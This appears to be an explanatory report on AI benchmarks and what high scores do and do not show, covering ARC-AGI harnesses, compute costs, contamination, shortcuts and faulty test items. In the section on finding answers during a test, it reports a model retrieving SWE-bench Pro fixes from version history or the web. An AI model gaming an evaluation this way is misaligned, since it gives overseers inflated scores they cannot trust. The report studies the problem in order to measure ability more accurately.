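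The Tower of Hanoi result still supports a narrower claim, that reasoning models of mid-2025 made mistakes in long mechanical procedures and that a larger token limit didn't prevent them. An agent that can run code can avoid these mistakes by writing Lawsen's program. Whether that is a fair use of tools or a way of hiding a weakness depends on the definition of general intelligence, as it did with the office assistant's notes.

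### Whether the cost will persist

If better answers need ever more compute, high scores may come from systems that are too expensive to use. Ord points out in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* that well-known charts of AI agents completing longer and longer tasks leave out the cost of the work. Epoch AI summarises his wider argument as saying that reinforcement learning helps mainly by teaching models to make use of longer outputs. Users pay for those outputs every time they run the model, whereas a developer pays for training only once.

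Ord supports this with OpenAI's chart for o1, where using 100 times more compute for reinforcement learning raised AIME accuracy only from about 33% to 66%. At that rate, matching the gain from 100 times more inference compute would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning compute. Epoch AI considers this estimate shaky because the chart has few data points and no numbers on the compute axis, and training methods have probably improved since.

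Epoch AI's main objection is that the cost of a given ability falls quickly. Scoring about 27% on FrontierMath took 43 million output tokens with o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. After adjusting for token prices, the same score became about three times cheaper in eight months. Epoch AI estimates that costs generally fall by a factor of very roughly 5 to 10 per year, but cautions that small models trained to imitate large ones do unusually well on benchmarks and tend to be brittle.

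Much of this disagreement comes from considering costs to different buyers. If Epoch AI's trend continues, the cost per solved Erdős conjecture might fall from $10,000 to between $1,000 and $2,000 within a year. That would help anyone who wants results like today's. But someone who wants the best results available that year would still have to pay for the newest model and its long runs, which is the cost that worries Ord.

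*Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues that a frontier model that costs more to run isn't necessarily worse value. A job that takes a person ten times as long will naturally use more tokens, so the relevant figure is the AI's cost as a fraction of the person's. In another analysis, Redwood Research found that this fraction had not risen across successive leading models. The length of task that models could complete kept doubling about every three months, even with AI spending capped at 1/32 of the human cost. This is good evidence that recent progress on those tasks did not come just from spending more.

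### What a bought score says about ability

A program that tries every number from 1 to 1,000 and checks each against the answer key would get full marks on the counting problem, whose answer is 266, without being able to count. Astra can't have got its Erdős results this way, because there are so many possible proofs that blind attempts would almost never produce a valid one. Success after many attempts is therefore strong evidence of ability only when guessing is very unlikely to work.

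It also matters whether the model or an outside test picks out the correct answer. o3 had to choose its answers without seeing ARC Prize's answer key, so its score partly reflects how well it chose. If DeepSeek-Coder were given a new bug without tests, 15.9% would be a better guide to its chance of fixing it than 56%.

How much compute to allow depends partly on the definition of general intelligence. Chollet's formula would not penalise o3 for its 1,024 attempts. Under the economic definition in OpenAI's charter, a price of $3,400 per puzzle would count heavily against o3, since nobody would pay that for something a person can do in a few minutes.

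People also do better with more time and money, so a comparison should give people and models the same budget. At $50 an hour, $300 buys six hours of a mathematician's work on a conjecture that may have been open for decades. Few mathematicians, if any, could settle 2 of the 68 with six hours for each. Astra's 3% may therefore already be above the human baseline for that budget, although nobody seems to have measured that baseline.

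## ARC-AGI and the effect of the test setup

Test conditions other than compute can also change a score greatly. On ARC Prize's ARC-AGI-3, Astra scored far higher with one harness than with another, and the higher score cost less to obtain. The dispute over which kind of result should count began in July 2026 with an older OpenAI model.

### Grid puzzles

François Chollet published the first test, ARC-AGI-1, in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, typically three. The solver works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then applies it to a new grid and gets two attempts. Language models receive the grids as arrays of digits, with one digit per colour. A made-up task with a single example pair might look like this:

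| Example input | Example output | Test input | Solution |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 0 0 5 0 | 3 3 3 5 0 | 0 0 0 0 5 | 0 0 0 0 5 |
| 0 0 0 5 0 | 0 0 0 5 0 | 2 0 0 0 5 | 2 2 2 2 5 |
| 4 0 0 5 0 | 4 4 4 5 0 | 6 0 0 0 5 | 6 6 6 6 5 |

Any colour on the left edge extends to the right until it meets the wall of 5s. Real tasks use grids of up to 30 by 30 cells, but they too require only ideas such as objects, simple geometry and counting, which children typically acquire before the age of four. Every task has a different rule, so memorised solutions don't help, and three examples are too few for ordinary statistical learning. Chollet wanted to isolate the ability to work out an unfamiliar rule from very little data.

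ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps the format but requires longer reasoning, often with several rules that interact. In the made-up task, the colour of a corner cell might decide whether the lines stop at the wall or pass through it. ARC Prize's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that people take an average of about 30 seconds on a task from the first test and about 300 seconds on one from the second. The foundation tested over 400 people in San Diego to find out whether people could solve the new tasks. It did so in person, on rented computers, to keep the tasks from leaking, according to notes published by AI Engineer on a talk by the foundation's president, Greg Kamradt.

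### Scores on the first two tests

The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of ARC-AGI-1's private tasks with a program that tried combinations of handwritten operations. In 2024 the best score rose to 53.5% through test-time training, which adjusts a model's weights on the examples in each new task. OpenAI's o3 beat that score that December, and in June 2026 Claude Fable 5 scored 98.5%.

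Progress on ARC-AGI-2 was faster. Around its launch, Claude 3.7 scored 0.0% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 1.3%, according to eWeek's *New AI Benchmark ARC-AGI-2 ‘Significantly Raises the Bar for AI’*. By December 2025, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% at $2.20 per task, and GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% the following July. The harness already affected scores on this test. *ARC Prize 2025* describes a harness by the company Poetiq that has a model repeatedly improve its solution in response to feedback. This harness raised Gemini 3 Pro's score from 31% to 54% and the cost per task from $0.81 to $31.

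The same report found signs of a new kind of overfitting, which means learning peculiarities of the training material that don't carry over to new problems. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning described 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC tasks use those colours for those digits, but the prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC nor its colour code.

This can happen without the private tasks leaking. A developer can have a model invent tasks in the same style, solve them, check the solutions and train on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, few of the private ones would require anything very new. ARC Prize believes that models have had this kind of preparation, by accident or by design, and that it helps them, though ARC Prize can't say how much. The colour code is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC data, which has been public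 since 2019, but much weaker evidence that the score overstates the model's ability.

### Games without instructions

In March 2026 ARC Prize released ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the puzzles with turn-based games. The player sees a 64-by-64 grid of cells in up to 16 colours. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or select a cell. Nobody explains what the controls do or what counts as winning.

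The game tu93, for example, is a kind of maze with guards and moving patrols. A new player has to experiment to learn what each key does, what happens on meeting a guard, how the patrols move and what ends the level. The first level of each game is a tutorial, and later levels combine elements introduced in earlier ones. The 25 public games have 183 levels, according to *Schema* (2026), a paper that tests its own method on them.

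ARC Prize designed the games to test four abilities that grid puzzles mostly leave out or test only in part: exploring, building a model of how the environment works, choosing a goal, and planning how to reach it. The games contain no words, numbers or cultural conventions, such as green for "go", so that outside knowledge doesn't help. The designers ran programs that pressed buttons at random for up to a million steps to check that luck alone wouldn't get a player past the tutorial.

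Another 110 games are private, half for testing commercial models and half for ARC Prize's competition. The foundation suspected overfitting on the earlier tests, so it made these games harder than the public ones and gave them mostly different mechanics. Practising on the public games should therefore help less than practising on public grid puzzles did.

Ten people tried each candidate game for the first time and were prompted to stop after about 20 minutes. ARC Prize considered a game for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. In total, 486 people made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, and half the attempts lasted less than seven and a half minutes. ARC Prize left out sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort.

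### Scoring a level by its actions

A model's score on a level depends on how many actions it needs. If the human baseline for the level is h actions and the model takes a, then

level score = (h/a)²

If the baseline is 20 actions, a model that also takes 20 scores 100%, one that takes 40 scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 4%. ARC Prize stops the model at five times the baseline, and an unfinished level scores zero. A model that beats the baseline earns a small bonus. The paper's text caps the level's score at 115%, but the formula as printed would allow 132%.

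*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) notes that restarting a level also counts as an action. Reasoning does not, so a model could reason for an hour before each key press without lowering its score. The score measures how much experience of the game the model needs, not how much computation.

Later levels count for more. In a game with six levels, the weights are 1/21 for the first, 2/21 for the second and so on up to 6/21. A model that completes the first five levels at the human baseline gets 15/21, or 71%. If it takes twice as many actions on each, it gets 18%. A game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels completed, so bonuses can't make up for unfinished levels. The final score is the average over all games.

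The squaring and the weights help explain the tiny scores at launch, when the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, got 0.5%. A model that finished only the tutorial level of every six-level game, using three times the baseline number of actions, would also score about 0.5%.

A score of 100% is well above what a typical person gets, because players who got stuck don't count towards the baseline. OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's gameplay logs that the average tester scored 48% on the public games.

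### What the official harness discarded

ARC Prize wanted its official scores to reflect the model rather than the skill of whoever built the software around it (the harness), so it gave every model the same short prompt and no tools. It had some evidence that specially built harnesses don't generalise. It had researchers develop harnesses for three public games, then tested them on the full public set. With a harness from Duke University, Opus 4.6's score rose from 0.0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0.0% on another.

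In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. The score puzzled OpenAI because the model had finished Pokémon FireRed, so its researchers looked through the attempts. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes what they found.

Sol reasons privately before it acts, and the harness deleted this reasoning after every action. On each new turn, the model still had its past moves and the brief notes that went with them, but it had to work out the game again.

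The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. Each frame has 4,096 cells, so at most 42 frames fit. People take about 50 actions to complete level 6 of the public game vc33, and a model that needed as many would have lost the start of the level before finishing it.

OpenAI ran Sol again with two settings from its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning in the history, and the other, called compaction, summarises a history that has grown too long instead of cutting it off. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. It also produced about a sixth as many output tokens, since it no longer had to reinterpret the game before every move. OpenAI gives no separate score for each setting, so it is unclear which helped more.

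The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compared Sol's 38.3% with the 30.2% that ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) had reported five days earlier for Anthropic's Opus 5. The comparison doesn't establish which model was better, because Opus 5 played the semi-private games, which are harder. With the same harness for both sets, Sol scored 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones.

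Chollet largely accepted OpenAI's point. According to The Decoder, he said harnesses that are made for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format remain off limits, while general settings available to every customer are fair. He acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but found this acceptable if testers clearly report the settings and the cost.

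Comparisons within the official harness weren't perfectly even either. In its thread *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize said it had changed the standard prompt to more explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. It didn't retest the six models it had already run, because this would have cost about $40,000.

### Astra in two harnesses

When Astra came out in September, ARC Prize tested it both ways. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model chooses to write. The Provider Adapter harness also keeps the hidden reasoning and uses the company's own compaction. ARC Prize published the score and total cost on the semi-private games at each level of reasoning effort. With costs rounded to the nearest $100, the results were:

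| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Adapter score | Standard cost | Adapter cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,100 | $17,300 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,300 | $18,100 |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% | $40,700 | $18,800 |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,100 | $19,300 |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,200 | $21,300 |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% | $49,800 | $23,500 |

The effort level changes scores by up to 45 points in the Standard harness and by about three in the Provider Adapter. Astra scores higher with no reasoning effort in the adapter than with maximum effort in the Standard harness. But the adapter's scores are all close to the maximum, so more effort could not raise them much. With only 55 games, differences of a point or so between the adapter's scores may be noise.

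In both harnesses, the highest reasoning effort cost the least. A model that understands a level sooner needs fewer turns, and it has to process the history again on each turn. The savings from fewer turns probably outweighed the cost of the longer reasoning. Even so, the cheapest run cost about $315 per game, while human testers earned $12.78 per attempted game before bonuses.

Oddly, in the Standard harness, the model scores twice as high with reasoning effort set to "none" as with "low". This is possibly because a model without private reasoning does its thinking in the visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, it might do some of that thinking privately and then lose it. ARC Prize's post doesn't discuss this, and ruling out chance would require repeated runs.

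Astra's notes in the games were terse and precise. In s5i5, a game with parts that extend and retract, it planned a sequence of moves as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where 8 and 10 stand for colours. It invented this shorthand while playing. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but thought Astra's notes packed in more information.

### Which result describes the model

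Testing every model in the same harness removes one source of difference between their scores. If each company's model runs in that company's own setup, a higher score may come from a better way of summarising old messages rather than from a better model. The Next Web points out that the most widely repeated comparison, Astra's 99.9% against Sol's 7.8%, used a different harness for each model. With the Standard harness for both, the scores are 62.7% and 7.8%, which is still a very large improvement.

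A minimal setup can also expose weaknesses that a more helpful one would hide, and ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve the games in the Standard harness. For *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize wrote out a correct strategy for each public game and used coding agents to find where the models' reasoning departed from it. This kind of analysis is valuable, but some of the faults it attributes to the model may come from the harness. OpenAI says this analysis prompted its own, which traced much of Sol's confusion to the deleted reasoning.

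The human testers could remember their reasoning from one move to the next. A system's memory is part of how it works, and OpenAI trains its models to build on reasoning that stays in the conversation. Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also want to test whole systems as people use them. On this view, the Provider Adapter result describes Astra better than the Standard one.

The adapter also comes reasonably close to meeting the condition that people and models have the same tools, since it gives Astra a working memory of the game but no way to run code. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let it write programs. In the game tu93, Astra wrote a maze solver, then added programs for combat and for predicting the patrols. ARC Prize attributes those results to the model and its tools together, because its human testers had no code interpreter or scratch pad.

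The Next Web reports that Opus 5 cleared every level with a harness built by Nvidia, up from a score of 30.2% in the official test. How much this shows about Opus 5 depends on how far Nvidia's engineers tailored the harness to these games. Conditions in the competition differ even more. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) reports that entrants get nine hours on a single graphics processor with no internet access, so they can't call a model like Astra.

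The Standard harness has an advantage for ranking models, but the adapter result seems more relevant to a claim about general intelligence, because its settings weren't made for these games and because people don't have to reconstruct their own reasoning after every move. ARC Prize now reports both.

### What ARC Prize concludes

With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models learned to finish the games, because it thought models would need to explore more. Instead, it found that leading models generally play about as efficiently as people once they have understood a game. ARC Prize concludes that Astra has surpassed human action efficiency, and calls the model a step change.

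The comparison is limited on the human side because ARC Prize paid its testers for finishing games, not for saving actions, so some may have pressed keys freely to see what happened. According to OpenAI, the models aren't told how the test scores them either. But they can reason at length between moves, while a person with 20 minutes per game will often find it quicker to try something.

ARC Prize gives two reasons for not calling Astra an AGI. It said when it launched ARC-AGI-3 that saturating the test would not prove AGI. The games also have fixed rules, definite goals and a narrow format, so they leave out much of the complexity and open-endedness of the real world. Mike Knoop, who co-founded the foundation with Chollet, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to The Next Web.

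This makes the test more informative when a model fails than when it succeeds. ARC Prize defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. A system that can't learn simple games that people learn in minutes doesn't meet that definition, but one that can may still fail to learn other things. A model could also succeed through the kind of preparation that ARC Prize suspected on the grid puzzles. ARC Prize warns in its paper that a developer could train a model on many imitation games, and it doesn't report in its post on Astra whether it looked for signs of this.

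### Later results and a successor

By November 2026, models from three companies had nearly perfect scores on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize's *Results* lists these among others:

| Model | Date (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 | September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | September | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 98.5% | 91.3% | 97.46% |
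| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash 1017 | October | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| Inkling 2 Small | November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.55% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
| GPT-6.2 | November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The list doesn't include the harness used for each score. It seems to show each model's better result, since it has GPT-6 at 99.95% and not 62.7%. ARC-AGI-3 no longer separates the leading models, but it still separates some models with similar scores on ARC-AGI-2's grid puzzles. Sonnet 5.5 and Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, are about two points apart on ARC-AGI-2 and 70 points apart on ARC-AGI-3. Some of that gap may come from the setup if the two models ran in different harnesses.

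As of 20 November, the list did not include a fourth test. In March, Knoop had announced plans for a new version every year up to a fifth, according to TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026). After Astra's result, the foundation said it was exploring how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, meaning AI systems that improve AI systems.

Such a test might have to give up the principle behind the first three. Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. Improving an AI system isn't easy for regular people, and neither is open-ended innovation in most fields. If ARC Prize tests these abilities because it can no longer find simple tasks that the best models fail, that would be evidence, by Chollet's criterion, that AGI is close. Any such tasks it does find will show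 more precisely what models like Astra still lack.

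## What can separate a high score from the ability it stands for

Even when everyone accepts the harness and the budget, a high score can mislead if the test items don't measure what their designers intended. A language model can pass a medical licensing exam without being able to practise medicine. A typical exam question gives the pulse, blood pressure and history of a 58-year-old man with chest pain, and the candidate chooses which of five drugs to give first. A doctor has to find out most of this information herself, from a patient who may not mention the pills he stopped taking last week, and she has to come up with the treatment options on her own.

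A medical licensing exam works reasonably well for people because almost everyone who takes it has also spent years examining patients under supervision. A model has no such experience, so passing shows that it can answer exam questions but is much weaker evidence than a person's pass that it could work as a doctor.

### Construct validity

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) defines construct validity as the degree to which a benchmark score provides evidence for claims about the ability the benchmark targets. The idea comes from psychology, where researchers wanted to test things they couldn't observe directly, such as personality.

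Validity has several parts that researchers can check separately. A test has content validity if its items cover all the important aspects of the ability, and a written medical exam falls short because it leaves out talking to patients. A test has predictive validity if its scores predict later performance, convergent validity if they agree with other tests of the same ability, and discriminant validity if they don't depend on unrelated abilities. If a model's medical score dropped whenever it had to answer in an unusual file format, the exam would partly be a test of formatting.

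To find out how well benchmark designers deal with this, Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, published between 2018 and 2024. They found 2,189 whose titles or abstracts mentioned both benchmarks and language models. GPT-4o mini narrowed these down to 522, and 29 expert reviewers kept the 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one. The reviewers then answered 21 questions about each paper. Some of the results were:

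| What the papers did | Share |
| --- | --- |
| Defined the ability they wanted to measure | 78% |
| Used an exact match with the answer key for at least some scoring | 81% |
| Reused data from existing benchmarks | 43% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16% |

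Of the definitions, 48% were contested, meaning that other researchers would define the same ability differently or that no clear definition exists.

Reusing exam questions in a benchmark can introduce flaws that are easy to overlook. Students take the AIME mathematics competition without a calculator, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. Bean and colleagues point out that a model's score on these problems therefore wouldn't predict how well it handles larger numbers.

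These percentages are approximate, because agreement between two reviewers reading the same paper averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review also records only what papers reported, and a benchmark can be valid even if its paper never argues that it is. But nearly half the papers offer no evidence of construct validity, so readers have little reason to assume that a benchmark has it.

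### Contamination

SWE-bench, a benchmark of real programming work, is unusually exposed to contamination. It uses bug reports from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a report and the code as it was before the repair, and must write a repair that passes tests it can't see. But the original repairs have been public for years, and many developers train models on these projects.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a way to detect this in SWE-bench Verified, a selection of 500 of these tasks. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question three other models. GPT-5 had each task's bug report, correct repair and tests, and 15 turns to get the other model to reproduce details it could only have learned in training. Other models graded the answers and checked that GPT-5 hadn't given too much away. Gemini 3 Flash recited details of the bug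 report and the repair, including the exact line numbers, when given only a task's ID. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also reproduced repairs.

Reciting an answer shows that a model has seen it, but not how many points this added to its score. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks the company had judged almost impossible. One required a setting called "edit_only", which the task description did not explicitly ask for, and the model's reasoning included the approximate software version that had introduced it. If memory explains all 31 solutions, it added about 6 points to the score. It may also have helped on ordinary tasks, by an unknown amount.

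Another method is to compare old items with ones that are too new to be in the training data. ExploitBench tests whether a model can turn known software vulnerabilities into working attacks. OpenAI built a second version from vulnerabilities of the previous three months, partly because of concerns about contamination:

| Model | ExploitBench | June–August 2026 version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6 Astra | 100.0% | 39.0% |
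| GPT-5.6 Sol | 78.5% | 5.5% |

A perfect score on the old version was a poor guide to performance on recent vulnerabilities. Contamination may not explain all of Astra's 61-point drop, because the new vulnerabilities may be harder to exploit. Astra's lead over Sol didn't come only from having memorized more, since it succeeded seven times as often as Sol on the new items.

### Finding the answer during the test

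A model can also look up the answer during the test. The software company Hyrax (2026) reports that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, studied this on SWE-bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench Verified. For 63% of the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.8 had found the fix in the project's version history or on the web. When Cursor blocked both, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%.

This fall is smaller than you might expect from the 63%. Tasks with a looked-up repair made up about 55 points of the original score, and the model lost only 14. It could evidently solve about three quarters of those tasks without looking up the repair. Copying therefore doesn't prove a model lacks the ability, but the score can't be used to measure it. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models,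 dropped SWE-bench Pro for this reason.

### Shortcuts

A shortcut gives the right answer without the reasoning that the item was meant to test. The answer to the counting problem in the first section was 266. A model could skip the careful adding and subtracting and multiply 1,000 by 1/2, 2/3 and 4/5, the shares of numbers that aren't divisible by 2, 3 and 5. This gives 266.7, which rounds down to 266.

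Changing the numbers exposes the shortcut. If the problem uses 7 instead of 5, the shortcut gives 285.7, which rounds down to 285, but the correct answer is 286. A tester can also reword the problem or add an irrelevant sentence, as Gema and colleagues did with their counting questions. Bean and colleagues recommend including such variations because language models are known to be sensitive to small changes in wording. Human exams rarely include several versions of the same question, so benchmarks that copy them miss this sensitivity.

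Even careful authors can overlook a shortcut. FrontierMath is Epoch AI's set of difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems, and Tier 4 is its hardest part. GPT-5.4 Pro solved a Tier 4 problem that no earlier model had solved, but it seems to have found a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the intended work. The problem's author hadn't known of the preprint, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. This wasn't cheating, because FrontierMath allows web searches. Finding an obscure paper that helps is a useful research skill, but it isn't the one the author meant to test.

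Models can sometimes solve problems without such help. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, quotes the mathematician Jay Pantone, who wrote the last Tier 4 problem to be solved. He said that AI systems used to look for numerical shortcuts, but that this solution was quite close to his own.

Models still get some questions wrong because of how they are worded. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 Pro regularly failed one of GSM8K's word problems, and some models advised walking to a nearby car wash to get a car cleaned. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) compares these failures to human cognitive biases, notes that people get the GSM8K question wrong too, and reports that such examples are increasingly hard to find.

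### Training for the test

An article from the University of Sydney (2026) compares developers who optimise their models for benchmarks to students cramming for an exam. Optimising for a benchmark can raise a model's score far more than the underlying ability, even if no test items leak.

Suppose a model solves half of the counting problems of each type. Of the 43 problems on a benchmark, 30 need the add-and-subtract method from the first section, but only one in ten counting problems in general does. A developer notices the pattern, generates 100,000 new problems of this type with a short program, and trains the model on them until it solves 95%. The benchmark score rises from 50% to 81%, while the model's success rate on counting problems in general rises from 50% to 54.5%.

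The model has learned something, and on a representative benchmark the gain would have been the same 4.5 points. But every benchmark overrepresents something, and competition gives developers a reason to find out what. Even without deliberate targeting, a team that tries twenty training recipes and keeps the one with the best benchmark scores will tend to pick one that suits those particular items. ARC Prize suspected this general kind of preparation on its grid puzzles.

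### Faulty items

A faulty item usually lowers scores because it rejects correct answers. OpenAI audited the 138 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its model o3 had failed to solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each one, and the audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks.

In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required details that a good solution didn't need. One task was to make a program take account of type hints, which are notes in Python code about what kind of data to expect. The tests tried to import a function called "get_annotation", which the task didn't mention, so a good solution with a different function name would fail. In another 18.8%, the tests covered features that the task didn't mention. One task described a single bug fix, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three bugs.

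About 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score about 84%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the faulty tasks probably accounted for most of the gap to 100%. Contamination raises scores on these same tasks, since a model that remembers the name "get_annotation" can pass.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, then audited it too and withdrew the recommendation. The best score on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of these tasks. AI agents and a researcher then checked the flagged tasks and found 200 broken, while a panel of five engineers per task found 249 broken. OpenAI estimates that about 30% of the public tasks are broken. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* reports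 an independent audit of the whole set, which judged 15–24% of the tasks unsolvable.

If a model could never pass a broken task, no score could exceed about 70%. Models reached 80.3% partly because some faults make tasks easier. The engineers judged the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks to be weak tests, which let incomplete repairs pass. Models may also have passed some of the overly strict tests by guessing the expected details or by finding the original repair. Because the faults can both raise and lower a score, adding 30 points would not correct it.

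Problems written by experts and kept private can contain errors too. In June 2026, Epoch AI corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 others, which together made up 42% of the benchmark, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. In Tier 4, the revision affected 19 of the original 50 problems. 量子位 reports that OpenAI had found more errors than expected, and that Epoch AI then used GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 to flag suspicious problems for mathematicians to check.

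Such errors had already lowered models' scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that a fault in the grader affected the scores on one problem, which GPT-5 Pro and four versions of GPT-5.2 had actually solved. Errors can also make a benchmark look harder than it is. In October 2025, Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported that 32 runs of GPT-5 had solved only one problem that no other run had solved. Wrong answer keys probably explain part of this apparent limit on what models could do, since a model can't get past a wrong key by trying again.

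A wrong answer key can even reward a mistake. If the key for the counting problem lists 299, a model that omits the last correction gets the point.

### Questions chosen because models fail them

Humanity's Last Exam, from January 2025, consists of difficult questions from dozens of academic fields. Experts wrote the questions, which Codesota's *Humanity's Last Exam* describes as "deliberately chosen to be unsolvable by current frontier models". At launch, OpenAI's o1 had the top score, 8.3%.

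This method made a low score inevitable. If a model answers half the questions in a large pool correctly 90% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, it scores 50% overall. Letting it try each question once and discarding those it gets right leaves a tenth of the easy half and nine tenths of the hard half. The same model scores 18% on the remaining questions. If the designers had kept only questions that it failed four times in a row, it would score 10%.

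The model is as capable as before, so neither figure measures its distance from human experts. A second model that is equally good overall but has unrelated strengths would score 50% on the remaining questions and look like a huge advance. Real models' strengths overlap much more than that, but some of the early improvement on a test like this may come simply from newer models failing on different questions.

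The filter also concentrates errors. Suppose 5% of the candidate questions have a wrong answer key, and the model correctly answers 80% of the sound ones. The filter removes most of the sound questions, but it keeps almost all the faulty ones because it marks correct answers to them as wrong. Faulty questions then make up 21% of the final test. According to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam*, the exam's designers paid people to find errors and removed the faulty questions, along with ones that a web search could easily answer, before settling on 2,500 questions in April 2025.

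The exam's creators predicted at launch that models might exceed 50% by the end of 2025, so they evidently didn't think 8.3% meant that AI had a long way to go. They were only slightly too optimistic. By 12 February 2026, the best score was 48.4%, while human experts scored around 90% in their own fields, according to Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026). OpenAI's table from September 2026 gives these scores with tools:

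| Model | Humanity's Last Exam |
| --- | --- |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 63.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 57.2% |

No individual expert would get close to 90% on the whole exam, since nobody is an expert in dozens of fields. The models probably already do better than any one person, though not as well as a panel with a specialist for each question. The University of Sydney article quotes the exam's creators as saying that a high score "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence".

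### What saturation shows

When Epoch AI released FrontierMath Tier 4 in July 2025, the best score was about 5%. Most contributors were professors and postdoctoral researchers, who spent weeks on a small research project and turned the result into a question that a computer could grade. According to 量子位, Epoch AI wrote on its page of sample problems that AI might not solve some of them for decades.

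Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* reports a score of 31% for GPT-5.2 Pro. GPT-5.4 Pro reached 38%. On the corrected version, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0%, and in September 2026 Astra scored 97.6%. Two of the 43 remaining problems are public and don't count, so Astra's score corresponds to 40 out of 41. Later that month, after Astra had solved the only problem that no model had solved before, Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated. The corrections probably explain part of the jump from 38% to 83%, but they can't explain a rise from 5% to 97.6%.

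This result shows that models can now solve hard mathematical problems that have a definite answer and would take a specialist hours or days. It also shows that a score of 5% is weak evidence of how soon models will do well on a benchmark. If most of the problems are about equally hard, scores stay near zero until models approach that level of difficulty, then rise quickly. A forecaster who looked only at the 5% could not have told whether the models were just short of that level or far below it.

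Saturation is much weaker evidence about other abilities. Astra solved 2 of the 68 open conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős. Epoch AI's *AI in math* ranks Astra first in mathematics but behind Claude Fable 5.1 in software engineering. In May 2026, before Astra, Epoch AI's staff labelled the parts of an IKEA product and asked models which step of the instructions first used each part. The best models scored about 40%, while informal trials suggested that people could do the task in well under half an hour.

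The usual reasoning benchmark is text-only, quick to do, easy to grade and within the reach of human experts. Epoch AI suggests making harder tests by giving up at least one of these features. The furniture test is not text-only, and FrontierMath Erdős is beyond the reach of human experts.

### Private, fresh and unsolved problems

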